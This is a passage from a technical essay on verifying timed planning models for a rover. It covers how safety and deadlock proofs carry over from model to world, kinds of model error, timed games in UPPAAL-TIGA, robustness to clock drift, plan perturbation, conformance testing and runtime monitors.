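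A minimum separation ε between interfering events can make the check miss short unsafe states. The recording action interferes with any event that changes `moving` or `arm-out`, so it must occur at least ε after the event that creates the unsafe state and at least ε before the one that ends it, which is impossible if the state lasts less than 2ε. Setting ε to zero for the check avoids this, because the action then only has to fall strictly between the two events. Every plan allowed under a larger ε is still allowed.

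A more serious gap is that the pipeline can miss violations in runs that cannot finish. Suppose the modeller tried to enforce the rule by requiring the arm to be stored at the end of the drive, and the rover cannot store its arm while moving. The model still lets the rover set off with its arm out, but the drive can then never end. No valid plan can contain a drive that never ends, so the pipeline could certify that `violated` is unreachable. A planner that uses the model would never propose such a drive, but an executive that starts actions one at a time, without a complete plan, could send the real rover off with its arm out.

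One precaution is to run the check on a copy of the model without any conditions that apply during an action or at its end. Removing conditions cannot remove plans, so a certificate for the copy also holds for the original. In the copy, the drive can end, and the check finds the violation. This method produces more false alarms, and some runs may still be unable to finish, for example if two actions with fixed durations have to end at the same instant and their ends interfere.

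A more thorough solution would be to check whether any run makes `violated` true, including runs whose actions cannot finish. TChecker can search for such a run, and the certificate checker can confirm that none exists in the automata. This approach still needs a proof that the automata include every unfinished run of the planning model. Wang and Abdulaziz construct their runs one moment at a time, which suggests that their proof could be extended to unfinished runs, but their construction starts from a complete, valid plan.

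## What does a proof about the model establish about the real world?

A certificate that passes every check still applies only to the planning model. To conclude anything about a real rover, an engineer must also assume that the model includes everything the rover can do. With that assumption, a short argument extends a safety proof to the real rover, but the same argument fails for deadlocks.

### When a safety proof carries over

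Treat the real rover and its surroundings as one more system of states and steps, where a step is anything that changes the state: an action, a delay or an outside event. Each real state corresponds to one or more model states. A rover 14 units into its first drive, for instance, corresponds to the location `gotoRock` with b = c1 = 14. The correspondence has to meet three conditions:

- **Start:** The real initial state corresponds to the model's initial state.
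- **Step:** If a real state w corresponds to a model state m, and w can change to w′, then m has a step to some state m′ that corresponds to w′.
- **Danger:** If a real state is unsafe, every model state that corresponds to it is unsafe too.

Katoen (2007), in *Simulation Preorder*, gives the first two conditions, with a stricter version of the third, as the definition of a simulation between two systems. If all three hold and the model cannot reach an unsafe state, neither can the real system. The proof is an induction on the length of a run:

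1. Take any real run w₀, w₁, …, wₙ. By Start, w₀ corresponds to the model's initial state m₀, which is reachable.
2. If wᵢ corresponds to a reachable model state mᵢ, then by Step the model can move from mᵢ to some mᵢ₊₁ that corresponds to wᵢ₊₁. This state is reachable too.
3. So wₙ corresponds to a reachable model state mₙ. If wₙ were unsafe, mₙ would be unsafe by Danger, which contradicts the proof about the model.

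If a model is an over-approximation, meaning it allows everything the real rover can do and possibly more, then a proof that the model is safe also holds for the rover. But a run that reaches the goal in the model doesn't prove that the rover can reach it, because the run may use a step the rover can't take.

Simulations also chain together, so if the planning model covers the rover and the automata cover the planning model, the automata cover the rover. Wang and Abdulaziz proved that the automata cover the planning model, at least for complete plans. No proof assistant can prove that the planning model covers the rover, because the rover is not a formal object.

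### Why freedom from deadlock does not carry over

The repaired model with one rock has no time limit yet on the drive home. The rover unloads on arrival, can't turn straight back to the site, and may spend any length of time in `gotoS`. `A[] not deadlock` holds in this model, but the real rover could sink into sand on the way home and never move again.

Sitting in the sand corresponds to waiting in `gotoS`, which the model allows forever, so every step of the real rover still matches a step in the model. Safety verdicts therefore still apply. The rover never drives home without a rock in the model, so the real rover never does either. But the real rover is in a deadlock, because it can't take the model's exit from `gotoS`.

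Chaki, Clarke and colleagues give an even smaller example in *Automated, Compositional and Iterative Deadlock Detection*. If a system performs a few actions and then stops, merging all its states into one while keeping every transition turns the transitions into loops, so the merged system can act forever. *Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties* (2021) deals with the same asymmetry in Petri nets, another notation for concurrent systems. It shows that safety properties carry over from a simplified net even if the simplification hides deadlocks.

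*Algorithms for Synthesizing Priorities in Component-based Systems* (2011) points out that an under-approximation can be free of deadlock when the full system is not. An under-approximation includes only some of the system's possible behavior, so it may leave out the steps that lead to the deadlock.

What the engineer needs is a fourth condition:

- **Exit:** If a reachable model state allows an action, now or after a delay, so does every real state that corresponds to it.

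With this condition, a proof that the model has no deadlock also shows that the real system has none. A real deadlock would correspond to some reachable model state. Since the model has no deadlock, that model state allows an action. By Exit, the real state then allows one too, so it is not a deadlock.

Chaki and colleagues apply a similar condition when they merge states. Ordinarily, a merged state refuses an action only if every state inside it does, but under their rule one refusal is enough. If no reachable merged state then refuses every action, the original system has no deadlock. The stricter rule causes false alarms because if one state refuses only *a* and another refuses only *b*, the merged state appears to refuse both. Their tool removes such alarms by splitting the merged states again, and it found a bug in the real-time operating system MicroC/OS. But the tool compares two formal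 descriptions, so it could expose the rover's deadlock only if someone had already included the sand in the more detailed one.

A time limit in the model complicates this. If the drive home may last at most 20 units, a rover stuck in the sand breaks the Step condition after 20 units, because the model doesn't allow any more time to pass there. If every location has such a limit, no rover that satisfies the Step condition can be stuck forever. But satisfying the condition now requires the rover to finish every stage on time, so this result doesn't prove that a real rover can't get stuck.

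| Verdict about the model | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|
| No unsafe state is reachable | It leaves out no real step. |
| No deadlock is reachable | It leaves out no real step, and wherever it has an exit, reality has one too. |
| This plan reaches the goal | Every step of the plan works in reality. |

Checking for unsafe states and checking for deadlocks place conflicting requirements on a model. An engineer who adds behaviors to a model to cover unexpected events makes its safety verdicts more trustworthy, but the additions may let the model leave states where the real system would be stuck.

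### Six kinds of model error

A wrong initial state violates the Start condition, and a definition of "unsafe" that is too narrow violates the Danger condition. Wrong numbers, missing effects, missing variables and outside events violate the Step condition.

A proved result may not hold for the real rover if the model's numbers are wrong. The proved maximum for a trip in the repaired model is 49 units, and the battery lasts 60. If the ground is softer than expected and each drive takes 26 units, the trip can take 26 + 9 + 26 = 61 units, and the battery runs flat 1 unit before the rover gets home. The proof is still correct for the model, and running UPPAAL again would give the same answer.

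The Step condition fails as soon as a drive exceeds 20 units, but the battery limit holds until both drives exceed 25.5. A false premise therefore removes the guarantee without making an accident certain. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) describes a similar error at a road junction, where the lights turned green for the cross traffic while a slow tractor was only halfway across.

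Missing effects are harder to notice. A PDDL action changes only the facts it lists, so if picking up a rock also shakes the arm's latch loose and the action omits this, the model still lists the arm as stored. Sometimes an effect occurs only when actions are combined. Jackson (2006), in *What can we expect from program verification?*, imagines a machine tool whose software controls each of its two motors correctly, but starting both at once under full load overloads the power supply. A rover whose arm and wheels share a battery could have the same problem.

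The rover model also leaves out how much charge the battery has left, though it records how long the rover has been away. Clock b resets to zero at every departure, as if the battery were full, even though the rover may leave the spacecraft as soon as it arrives. Two of the longest trips in a row take 98 units, with no time to recharge between them. The five-zone proof that the rover stays within its battery limit for any number of trips therefore holds only if the rover recharges instantly.

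Outside events are steps that no action of the system causes. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the system's designers had not anticipated. According to Smith, the officials who assessed the threat doubted the report partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

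Jackson calls the risk of a wrong initial state the "initialization concern". Software for a lift, for example, may assume that the lift starts at a floor with its motor off. If the rover's battery starts with enough charge for only 45 units, the rover can fail on its first trip even though every rule in the model is right. Planners are especially prone to this error because each new problem has its own initial state. McCluskey and colleagues therefore treat assessing the accuracy of the problem description as a separate task from assessing the accuracy of the model.

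Finally, the unsafe condition may be too narrow. Smith gives the example of a program that should split a number C into two factors, with the specification A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which provably meets the specification but is useless. If the programmer rules out 1, the next version may return −1 and −14. Similarly, a rover that gets home with 11 units to spare but drives into the spacecraft still satisfies the battery rule.

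A model checker can't detect any of these errors directly, because it examines only the model. Jackson doubts that people can find them all either. The terms in a formal description have imprecise boundaries, continuous quantities need approximating, and there is no limit to the things that might make an assertion false. Jackson writes that, for the physical world, "logic can show only the presence of errors, never their absence". A tool could still help by showing which assumptions a deduction used, such as that the two motors do not affect each other.

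The usual way of reviewing a model can also miss what a safety proof needs. McCluskey and colleagues describe a procedure that checks whether, when an action's preconditions hold in the application, the action could be carried out and would have the listed effects. This is a good test of whether plans will work, and it bears on the Exit condition, but it tests the Step condition poorly because it covers only what is in the model, not everything that could really happen. For example, a reviewer could approve every action in the rover model this way without considering the sand.

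### When each step is only probably right

A proof about the model still limits the risk that a real rover reaches an unsafe state if steps with no match in the model are rare, even though nobody can rule them out. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the probability that the rover's next step has no match is at most ε. Then the probability that at least one of H steps has no match is at most Hε. If all H steps have a match, the transfer argument applies. So if the model can't reach an unsafe state, the real rover reaches one within H steps with probability at most Hε.

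A similar bound holds when the model itself contains probabilities. The total variation distance between two probability distributions μ and ν is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set A of outcomes:

TV(μ, ν) = sup |μ(A) − ν(A)|, over all sets A

Suppose that model and world have the same states and initial state, that the planner chooses actions in the same way in both, and that from every state their distributions over the next state are at most ε apart. If p is the chance of reaching an unsafe state within H steps, then

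|p(world) − p(model)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ Hε.

The proof runs the two systems side by side, using a standard fact stated in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026). For any two distributions, there is a way to draw one outcome from each so that the outcomes differ with probability exactly equal to the total variation (TV) distance between the distributions. So whenever the two runs are in the same state, their next states differ with probability at most ε. The runs remain in the same state as each other for all H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ, and in that case either both reach an unsafe state or neither does.

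With ε = 0.0001, or one step in ten thousand, the bounds are:

| Steps | Hε | 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63.2% |

For 100 steps, or 25 trips if only actions count as steps, the error is tolerable for many purposes. For 10,000 steps, the simple bound is 100%, which is useless because no probability can be higher. The sharper formula gives about 63%, and no tighter bound holds in general. For example, if the real rover has a 0.0001 chance of tipping over at each step and the model leaves this out, the chance of an accident within 10,000 steps is about 63% in reality and zero in the model.

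The worst case assumes that the run lasts all H steps. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) proves a tighter bound, which weights the ε for each step by the probability that the outcome is still undecided at that step. Therefore, if missions in the model take 100 steps on average to end, the real risk exceeds the model's by at most 1%, however large H is.

Cruder bounds can be very pessimistic. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) gives bounds that approach 1 exponentially fast over time, although the true difference is usually much smaller. The simulation lemma, a counterpart in reinforcement learning, limits how far a faulty model can distort an estimate of future reward. According to *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), the original version becomes vacuous at common settings, which weight distant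 rewards nearly as much as immediate ones.

It also matters that total variation compares sets of outcomes, not just single states. Suppose the model moves to one of 10,000 harmless states, each with probability 0.0001, and the world moves with the same probabilities to one of 10,000 other states, all one step from disaster. No single state's probability differs by more than 0.0001, but the model and the world never move to the same state. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) warns that under one published notion of closeness, the error can reach 1 in two steps, however small ε is.

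The bound is least useful for the most ordinary errors. If soft ground makes a drive take 26 units, it does so every time, so ε for that drive is close to 1, not 0.0001. Total variation also doesn't measure how far apart the outcomes are. If a drive always takes 20 units in the model and 20.1 in reality, the distance is 1, even though a tenth of a unit makes no difference to the battery. For such an error, the 11 units to spare are much more informative than ε.

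### Can a proof reach a physical machine?

Smith told the story of the moonrise to a congress on preventing nuclear war, and argued that a proof of correctness would not have helped. Every model must leave things out to be usable, but a machine acts in the whole world. Logicians have a precise theory of how a description fits a model, but Smith wrote that nobody has a theory of how a model fits the world. A "proof of correctness" compares a program with a specification that uses the same model, so Smith wanted computer scientists to call it a proof of "relative consistency". Tests in a simulator have the same limit, because a simulator is also a model.

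The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that algorithms are logical structures, which people can reason about deductively, but that a program running on a computer is part of a causal system. Deduction can't guarantee what such a system will do, so Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable method was "not even a theoretical possibility".

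Ten researchers replied to the journal in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that no one in the field claimed to offer absolute guarantees. Fetzer answered that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had claimed exactly that when he wrote that pure deduction from a program's text could reveal all the consequences of executing it.

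Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, omitted the words "in any given environment" when quoting Hoare's sentence, and a reader, Richard Dudley, wrote in to complain. Barwise replied that the missing words did not settle the matter, because "environment" can mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Hoare was right if it means the mathematical description, but if it means the physical surroundings, no deduction from a text could be enough.

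Still, the letter-writers were too quick to call Fetzer's target imaginary. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, considers Fetzer's argument valid only against someone who thinks verification makes all testing unnecessary. McCarthy (1989) came fairly close to that view in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft written against Fetzer, where he says the goal of verification is to eliminate testing programs on cases.

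The best reply to Fetzer is that his argument would apply equally to all applied mathematics, which, as Barwise points out, has the same gap between model and reality. No one can prove that a model fits the thing it represents, but people can have good evidence that it does, and then they are justified in relying on theorems about the model. Barwise calls forgetting the gap the "Fallacy of Identification", and he thought Fetzer's opponents were more prone to it than Fetzer was. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a quicker refutation by noting that if the specification is a trivial truth, a one-line proof shows that any program meets it. This shows that verification is not strictly "impossible", but it doesn't resolve the worry about specifications that matter.

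McCarthy also distinguishes between two kinds of specification, a distinction that fits planners well. For a program that directs aircraft to land, one specification covers the instructions it sends, given the signals it receives. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. The other specification is that the aircraft land safely, which depends on sensors, radio links, pilots following instructions, working aircraft and the absence of any aircraft outside the system. With a theory of all these, someone can prove that the first specification implies the second, but the proof is only as reliable as the theory.

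Such theories are very good in practice for computers. Paulson discusses seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof of its functions, and says the evidence suggests that people do not find bugs in verified code. seL4's developers still test the proof's assumptions, the timing, and whether the verified functions are the ones users wanted.

But this record is weak evidence for planning models. Jackson notes that engineers build computers to behave like their mathematical descriptions. A rover drives over natural terrain, so its driving times may differ from those in the model's table. Barwise likewise thought that modelling a computer was easy compared with modelling its surroundings and users. Planning models mostly describe those surroundings and users.

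A follower of Smith could also object to the transfer argument itself. It treats the real world as a system of states and steps, which is already a model, so the gap has only moved. That is true, and no further formalism will close it. The argument is still useful because its premise breaks down into plain claims that someone can go out and test. For the battery limit they are:

- No drive takes longer than 20 units.
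- No pick-up takes longer than 9 units.
- After one pick-up, the rover always drives home.
- The battery is full at every departure.
- A full battery lasts at least 49 units.

Checking the model again can shorten the list of assumptions that need testing. If the engineer deletes the minimum durations of 5 units for a drive and 3 for a pick-up, the longest trip still takes 49 units, so the battery limit doesn't depend on those minimums and the engineer doesn't have to test them. Smith conceded that building a proof has a similar benefit, since it forces designers to spell out their model and they find many bugs while doing so.

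Even if every timed drive so far has taken under 20 units, that doesn't prove the next one will. Such tests still tell us more than tests of software do. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Driving times usually change more gradually, so a hundred timed drives on varied ground do reveal something about the next. It therefore seems sensible to use proof for the logic of the plan, where a tiny change can have any effect at all, and measurement for the ground. But the ground can also change abruptly, as when a crust of sand that has held the rover's weight on every previous trip gives way.

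## How can the gap between model and world be bounded or watched?

A check can treat a measured range, such as 5 to 20 time units for a drive, optimistically or cautiously. Suppose an engineer asks UPPAAL for a run in which the rover brings home two rocks in one trip. This check is optimistic because UPPAAL can use any duration in each range, so it may return a run of 21 time units in which every drive and pick-up is as short as possible. The real rover can't control how long a drive takes, so this run doesn't prove that the trip is safe to attempt.

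### Letting the environment choose

A timed game is a timed automaton in which the controller takes some edges, called controllable, and the environment takes the rest, called uncontrollable. A strategy maps the run so far to a controllable action or to waiting. A strategy is winning if every run that follows it reaches the goal and avoids the unsafe states, whatever the environment does.

In the model with two rocks, the rover decides which way to turn after the first pick-up, and the environment decides how long each drive and pick-up lasts. Working backwards from the battery limit of 60 gives the latest time away from the spacecraft at which the rover can start each stage and still be certain of getting home:

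| Stage about to start | Latest safe value of b |
|---|---|
| Drive home | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Second pick-up | 40 − 9 = 31 |
| Drive to the second rock | 31 − 20 = 11 |

The rover leaves the first rock after 8 to 29 units. A winning strategy is to continue to the second rock if b ≤ 11, and otherwise to drive home, unload and make another trip. The engineer earlier added the limit b ≤ 11 to the model by hand, but a program that solves timed games can find it automatically.

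The strategy uses the time that has already passed but never the length of a drive that has not happened yet. Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, in *Analyzing Flexible Timeline-based Plans*, apply the same condition to flexible plans, which give a range of times for each event instead of an exact time. Let S_p be the schedule that a strategy produces when the uncontrollable events happen at the times p. Let S_p{≺x} be the times of those uncontrollable events that come before a controllable event x. A flexible plan is dynamically controllable if some strategy always meets the plan's constraints and, for all p, q and x, satisfies:

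S_p{≺x} = S_q{≺x} ⇒ S_p(x) = S_q(x)

In other words, if two histories look the same so far, the controller must act at the same time in both.

A plan can have many valid schedules and still fail this test. Suppose the rover must arrive at the rock between times 20 and 30, when the light is good. Leaving at 8 and driving for 15 units would work, but no departure time is safe, because a rover that leaves before 15 may arrive too early and one that leaves after 10 may arrive too late. If the light were good from time 15 instead of 20, the only safe departure time would be 10.

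### Verifying flexible plans with UPPAAL-TIGA

UPPAAL-TIGA is a version of UPPAAL that solves timed games. Cesta and colleagues give it the state variables and observer from their earlier translation, and add an automaton for each planned timeline. The observer's edges are all uncontrollable, so the controller cannot avoid an error by declining to report it. The query is:

`control: A[ not monitor.ERR U plan.Goal ]`

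UPPAAL-TIGA searches for a strategy that completes the plan on every run without an observer error. Cesta and colleagues argue that if it finds one, the plan is valid and dynamically controllable. If none exists, the tool returns a counter-strategy showing how the environment can make the plan fail.

The first tests, in *Flexible Plan Verification* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2009), used small plans with 10 to 35 time points and replaced up to 18 of the exact times with intervals. Average checking times ranged from about 35 to 52 milliseconds. In the later study, the plans covered up to 10 days of a space mission, and the slowest check took 8.2 seconds. However, those plans contained little uncertainty. An instrument activity of about two minutes could overrun by at most 10 seconds, whereas the rover's longest drive takes four times as long as its shortest.

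In *Using Validation and Verification Techniques for Robust Plan Execution*, Orlandini, Finzi and Cesta turned winning strategies into controllers for a planetary rover. The rover had to take one to five pictures and send them to an orbiter, and its activities could overrun by up to 20 seconds. The games were often hardest to solve for the missions that were easiest to plan, because with only one or two communication windows the planner added few constraints, which left UPPAAL-TIGA more possible timings to search. Building a controller took too long relative to the mission for all missions with five pictures, and for those with three or four pictures and few windows. Orlandini and colleagues recommend the method for planners that look only a short way ahead.

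They also computed controllers that finish as early as possible, but judged the gain negligible compared with the extra computation. That judgment is fair for long missions. With four pictures, four windows and no overruns, the average simulated time fell only from 409 to 404 seconds. With one picture, however, the gain seems worthwhile, because the average fell from 116 to 66 seconds.

A strategy can also branch, unlike a plan with a fixed list of actions. In *Planning Robust Temporal Plans*, Abdeddaïm, Asarin and colleagues give the example of a photographer waiting for a film star to leave a hotel between 5 and 10 in the evening. A newspaper accepts pictures until 8, and a television channel accepts them from 11. UPPAAL-TIGA's strategy sends the picture at once if the star leaves by 8 and otherwise waits until 11, whereas a plan from the conventional planner IxTeT always waits until 11.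 Abdeddaïm and colleagues point out that the environment's choices can include faults, so a strategy could also cover what to do when a wheel jams.

The games grow quickly when several machines act at once. Gu (2022), in *Formal Methods for Scalable Synthesis and Verification of Autonomous Systems*, used UPPAAL-TIGA to schedule vehicles in a quarry with three tasks and three places to visit. The tool solved the game for four vehicles in 18 seconds and for five in 54 minutes, but ran out of memory with six. Gu's alternative learns a strategy from random simulations and then verifies it with a model checker. A strategy that passes is correct, but the learning may never find one, even if one exists.

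Instead of solving one large game, *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (2025) looks for a single plan that remains safe and executable for every behaviour of the underlying machine. A planner proposes a plan, a verifier looks for a behaviour that breaks it, and the planner uses any failure to rule out similar plans. Other methods synthesize strategies, which requires a deterministic automaton, and making an automaton deterministic can enlarge it exponentially. *Synthesis of timeline-based planning strategies avoiding determinization* (2025) identifies a class of timeline rules that translate directly into deterministic automata. These rules concern the order of events, not their durations.

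All these guarantees hold only if the real values stay within the ranges in the model. An engineer who distrusts the 20-unit limit on drives can widen it, but the guarantees then become weaker. If drives may take 22 units, the latest safe departure for the second rock falls from time 11 to time 7. The rover never leaves the first rock before time 8, so it can no longer safely go on to the second. If drives may take 26 units, even a trip for one rock can take 61 units, and no strategy can guarantee that the rover collects a rock and gets home in time.

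### When any timing error is too much

Timed automata have perfect clocks and react at exact moments. Real clocks drift, and real programs take time to notice an event. To test whether this matters, an engineer can enlarge every guard and invariant by a small amount Δ:

- x ≤ c becomes x ≤ c + Δ.
- x ≥ c becomes x ≥ c − Δ.

To check Δ = 0.1 in UPPAAL, the engineer measures time in tenths of a unit, so x ≤ 20 becomes x ≤ 200, and then enlarges the constraint to x ≤ 201.

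On a trip for one rock, each of the three stages can now last Δ longer, so the longest trip takes 49 + 3Δ. This stays within the battery limit for Δ up to about 3.67. The model with two rocks is much more fragile because its guard, b ≤ 11, allows a trip of exactly 60 units. With the enlarged guard and three enlarged stages, the trip can take 60 + 4Δ, which exceeds the battery limit for every positive Δ. UPPAAL correctly verifies the original model as safe, but that result can't be relied on for any physical rover. Lowering the guard's bound from 11 to 10 makes the longest trip 59 + 4Δ, which is safe for errors of up to 0.25.

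A safety margin does not help if errors accumulate. Suppose two rovers share a narrow bridge, and each crosses it once every 10 minutes by its own clock. The second starts 5 minutes after the first, and crossing takes 1 minute. With perfect clocks, they never meet. If the first rover is 0.001 minutes late in every cycle and the second is 0.001 minutes early, the gap shrinks by 0.002 minutes each cycle. After 2,000 cycles, or about two weeks, the gap has fallen from 5 minutes to 1, and soon afterwards both rovers are on the bridge at once. A smaller error only postpones the collision. The rovers need a signal that resynchronises their clocks, or a lock on the bridge.

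Puri (2000) showed in *Dynamical Properties of Timed Automata* that an ordinary reachability check can miss such failures. Some states are unreachable with perfect clocks but reachable if the clocks drift at all. Puri's algorithm finds these states by searching the region automaton and adding every cycle of regions that touches the set found so far, because tiny errors can accumulate and carry the system to any point on such a cycle.

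*Robust Safety of Timed Automata* (De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues, 2008) proved that enlarging guards by Δ leads to the same set of states in the limit. An algorithm can therefore decide whether a model is safe for some positive Δ without trying values one by one. Under mild conditions on the automaton's clocks and cycles, this problem is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary reachability.

The value of Δ also determines how fast the controller's computer must be. *Almost ASAP Semantics* (De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin, 2004) shows that a program that repeatedly reads its inputs, computes and acts will behave as the enlarged model allows if Δ is greater than three times the length of that loop plus four times the length of a clock tick. For a loop of 10 milliseconds and a tick of 1 millisecond, any Δ above 34 milliseconds is enough. This covers delays in the computer but not delays caused by soft ground,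 which can lengthen a drive by several units.

### A simplified model that errs on the safe side

Timed automata cannot directly represent a vehicle that steers and accelerates along a curve. In Gu and colleagues' earlier model, a wheel loader moved along a coarse grid, with no proof that the grid covered the real motion. Gu's thesis replaces the grid with a simplification intended to include every collision that the detailed model allows. Checking is undecidable for the detailed model, a hybrid automaton, but decidable for the simplified one.

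The first step replaces the vehicle's curved track with its planned path, which is made of straight segments. Fan and colleagues had proved that the vehicle stays within a fixed distance of this path if its steering error has a Lyapunov function, a measure of the error that never grows as the vehicle steers. Let L be this distance plus the corresponding distance for a moving obstacle. If the obstacle's planned path never comes within L of the vehicle's, the two cannot collide.

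The second step checks positions only at intervals of ε, where

ε ≤ L / V

and V is the obstacle's top speed. The obstacle then moves at most L between checks. If L is 2 metres and V is 4 metres per second, the model has to check positions at least every half-second.

The proof of this second step seems to need a small correction. Gu argues that if an obstacle is more than L from the path at two consecutive checks but comes closer in between, it must have crossed the path and so moved more than L. But the obstacle could also pass the outside of a bend without crossing the path. With L = 2 metres, it could be 2.02 metres from the corner at both checks and 1.9 metres from it halfway between them, while moving less than 1.4 metres from one check to the next. Requiring a distance of at least 1.12L at each check would correct the proof.

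Gu used the method to test the same kind of collision-avoidance algorithm as in the earlier wheel loader study. The original version failed in every scenario. Sometimes its simulated magnetic forces pulled the vehicle towards the obstacle, and the back-and-forth livelock from the earlier study appeared again. After Gu corrected both faults, the algorithm avoided a single obstacle in every scenario. The largest check covered 12.3 million states in about a minute. With two obstacles, the model checker found a collision in 7.6 seconds.

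Some of these collisions may be false alarms, because the model counts any approach within L as a collision. The successful checks hold only if the bound on the steering error is right, obstacles keep their heading for several checks, and none appears too close for the vehicle to avoid. The last condition is reasonable for judging an algorithm, but a pedestrian who steps out from behind a truck can violate it.

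### Estimating the risk by simulation

Statistical model checking, which UPPAAL's statistical mode performs on random runs, keeps the curved motion and gives up the exhaustive search. In Gu's quarry model, one query was:

`Pr[<=110]([] !collided)`

The method estimates the probability that the vehicle avoids every collision for 110 time units. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 independent runs are enough to put the estimate within one percentage point of the model's true probability with 95% confidence. The number of runs needed does not depend on how many states the model has, so the method can handle models far too large to search.

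But the simulation's result depends on the probabilities the engineer assigns. If the simulated obstacles never swerve, no number of runs will show what happens when a real one does. Gu therefore uses simulation when the obstacles' behaviour has a known distribution, and the exhaustive check when an obstacle may appear at any time, from any direction. The exhaustive check can prove that a collision is impossible in the model. If a collision is possible, simulation can estimate how often it would happen.

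### Shaking a plan

The same idea can be used to test a single plan. In the workshop volume edited by Fox and colleagues, Fox, Howey and Long describe a version of the plan validator VAL that shifts the time of each action by a small random amount and checks the altered plan. By default it does this 1,000 times.

One test plan had to act near nine peaks and troughs in a machine's temperature. With shifts of up to 4 time units, only 122 of 1,000 altered plans were valid. VAL also searched for the largest shift the plan could tolerate and estimated it at about 3.159. The exact value, which the researchers could calculate for this simple example, is √10, or about 3.162.

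A plan from the 2002 planning competition was far less robust. It moved passengers by plane, with actions timed to within 0.001 time units of each other. When Fox, Howey and Long shifted times and durations by up to 0.001, only 43% of the altered plans were valid. In the most common failures, the plane left before a passenger had finished boarding. The original plan was valid in its model, but it required more precise timing than any airline could achieve.

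If all the altered plans succeed, the number of trials limits what the engineer can conclude. After 459 successes and no failures, they can be 99% confident that the plan succeeds more than 99% of the time under such shifts. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 times would take about 46,000 successes without a failure. The test also makes each shift independent, whereas soft ground would slow every drive on the trip. Independent shifts tend to cancel out, so the test can make a plan look safer than it is.

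### Comparing the model with recorded runs

Conformance testing checks whether a model could have produced the behaviour of a running system. In the same workshop volume, Bensalem, Bozga and colleagues apply it to the executive of K9, an experimental NASA rover. They translate each plan into timed automata, then generate a program that reads the recorded events and their times. The program tracks every state the automata could be in, given the events so far. If no state is left, the recording does not conform to the plan.

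NASA supplied 100 plans and recordings, and the program checked each recording within seconds. In one recording, a block of actions finished at the moment it started, although the plan required it to last at least one second. A person could easily miss this in a log, because every event was present and in the right order.

Bensalem and colleagues tested the executive against its plans, but the same method can test a planning model against the world. Suppose the rover reports when it leaves the spacecraft and when it reaches the rock, and the model says it must arrive within 20 time units. If 20 units pass without an arrival, the set of possible states becomes empty and the test fails, even before the drive ends. This failure is direct evidence that the model leaves out something the real rover can do, the kind of error that matters most for a safety proof.

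A recording that passes is much weaker evidence, because it covers only one run and only the events the rover reports. For example, a loose latch will not make a recording fail if no sensor measures it.

### Monitoring the proof's assumptions

Conformance testing can also run during the mission, as a monitor that raises an alarm when the real system departs from the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such monitors from a hybrid model that a theorem prover has shown to be safe. It produces a condition on two consecutive measurements that holds only if the model permits a step from the first to the second. The theorem prover checks this derivation too, so as long as the condition holds, the safety proof applies to the measured behaviour. Another kind of monitor checks whether a disturbance of limited size could make the system unsafe before the next measurement.

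For a trip to collect one rock, most of the assumptions behind the battery proof are easy to monitor:

| Alarm | Latest time away when it sounds | Can the rover still get home? |
|---|---|---|
| Battery not full before departure | 0 | Yes, it has not left. |
| Outward drive longer than 20 | 20 | Yes, by about 40, if the way back is no slower. |
| Pick-up longer than 9 | 29 | Yes, by 49, if it abandons the rock and drives normally. |
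| Drive home longer than 20 | 49 | Only if it is less than 11 units away. |

If soft ground makes every drive take 26 units of power, the monitor keeps the rover from running out. The alarm sounds when the rover has used 20 units on the way out, and the rover turns back and gets home having used about 40.

If only the way back is soft, the monitor can't keep the rover from running out of power. Suppose the drive out takes 20 units, the pick-up 9 and the drive home 32. The alarm sounds after 49 units, when the rover still needs 12 and has power for only 11. An earlier alarm on the drive home would not help, because the rover is already taking the fastest way back. A monitor prevents an accident only if a safe alternative is still available when the alarm sounds. The engineer could provide one by adding a larger battery reserve or a low-power mode in which the rover can wait for help.

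Deciding whether a safe alternative remains means solving a game against the environment. Schmalz and Jain's 2026 algorithm does this for models without clocks. For the rover, the limits of 40, 31 and 11 units show when each option closes, but they assume that a drive takes at most 20 units, which the alarm may have just disproved. The fallback should therefore depend on as few of the model's assumptions as possible. Stopping is often a good fallback for a quarry vehicle, but a poor one for a rover whose battery keeps draining.

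After an alarm, the controller also needs an action to take. A strategy from UPPAAL-TIGA covers only situations that can arise in its model, so it may contain no action for an unexpected one. Abdeddaïm and colleagues consider IxTeT's plans better suited to repair, because they leave some choices open until execution. However, replanning takes time, especially if the original goals are no longer achievable. In tests with up to eight pictures, UPPAAL-TIGA could prove within 25 seconds that no plan existed, while IxTeT ran out of memory on the largest problem. The rover has to keep enough battery in reserve to cover the time replanning takes.

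## Can a planning model written or learned by an AI system be verified?

When a monitor shows that the rover's planning model is wrong, an AI system could produce a better one in several ways. A language model could write the PDDL from an English description. A learning algorithm could work out the rules for each action from recorded runs. Or a neural network could learn to predict the rover's next state without any written rules.

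A model checker searches a planning model the same way whether the model came from an engineer or an AI system, and its results about the model are equally reliable. But there is less reason to believe that an AI system's model describes the rover accurately, because no engineer has thought through each rule.

### A wrong file that still works

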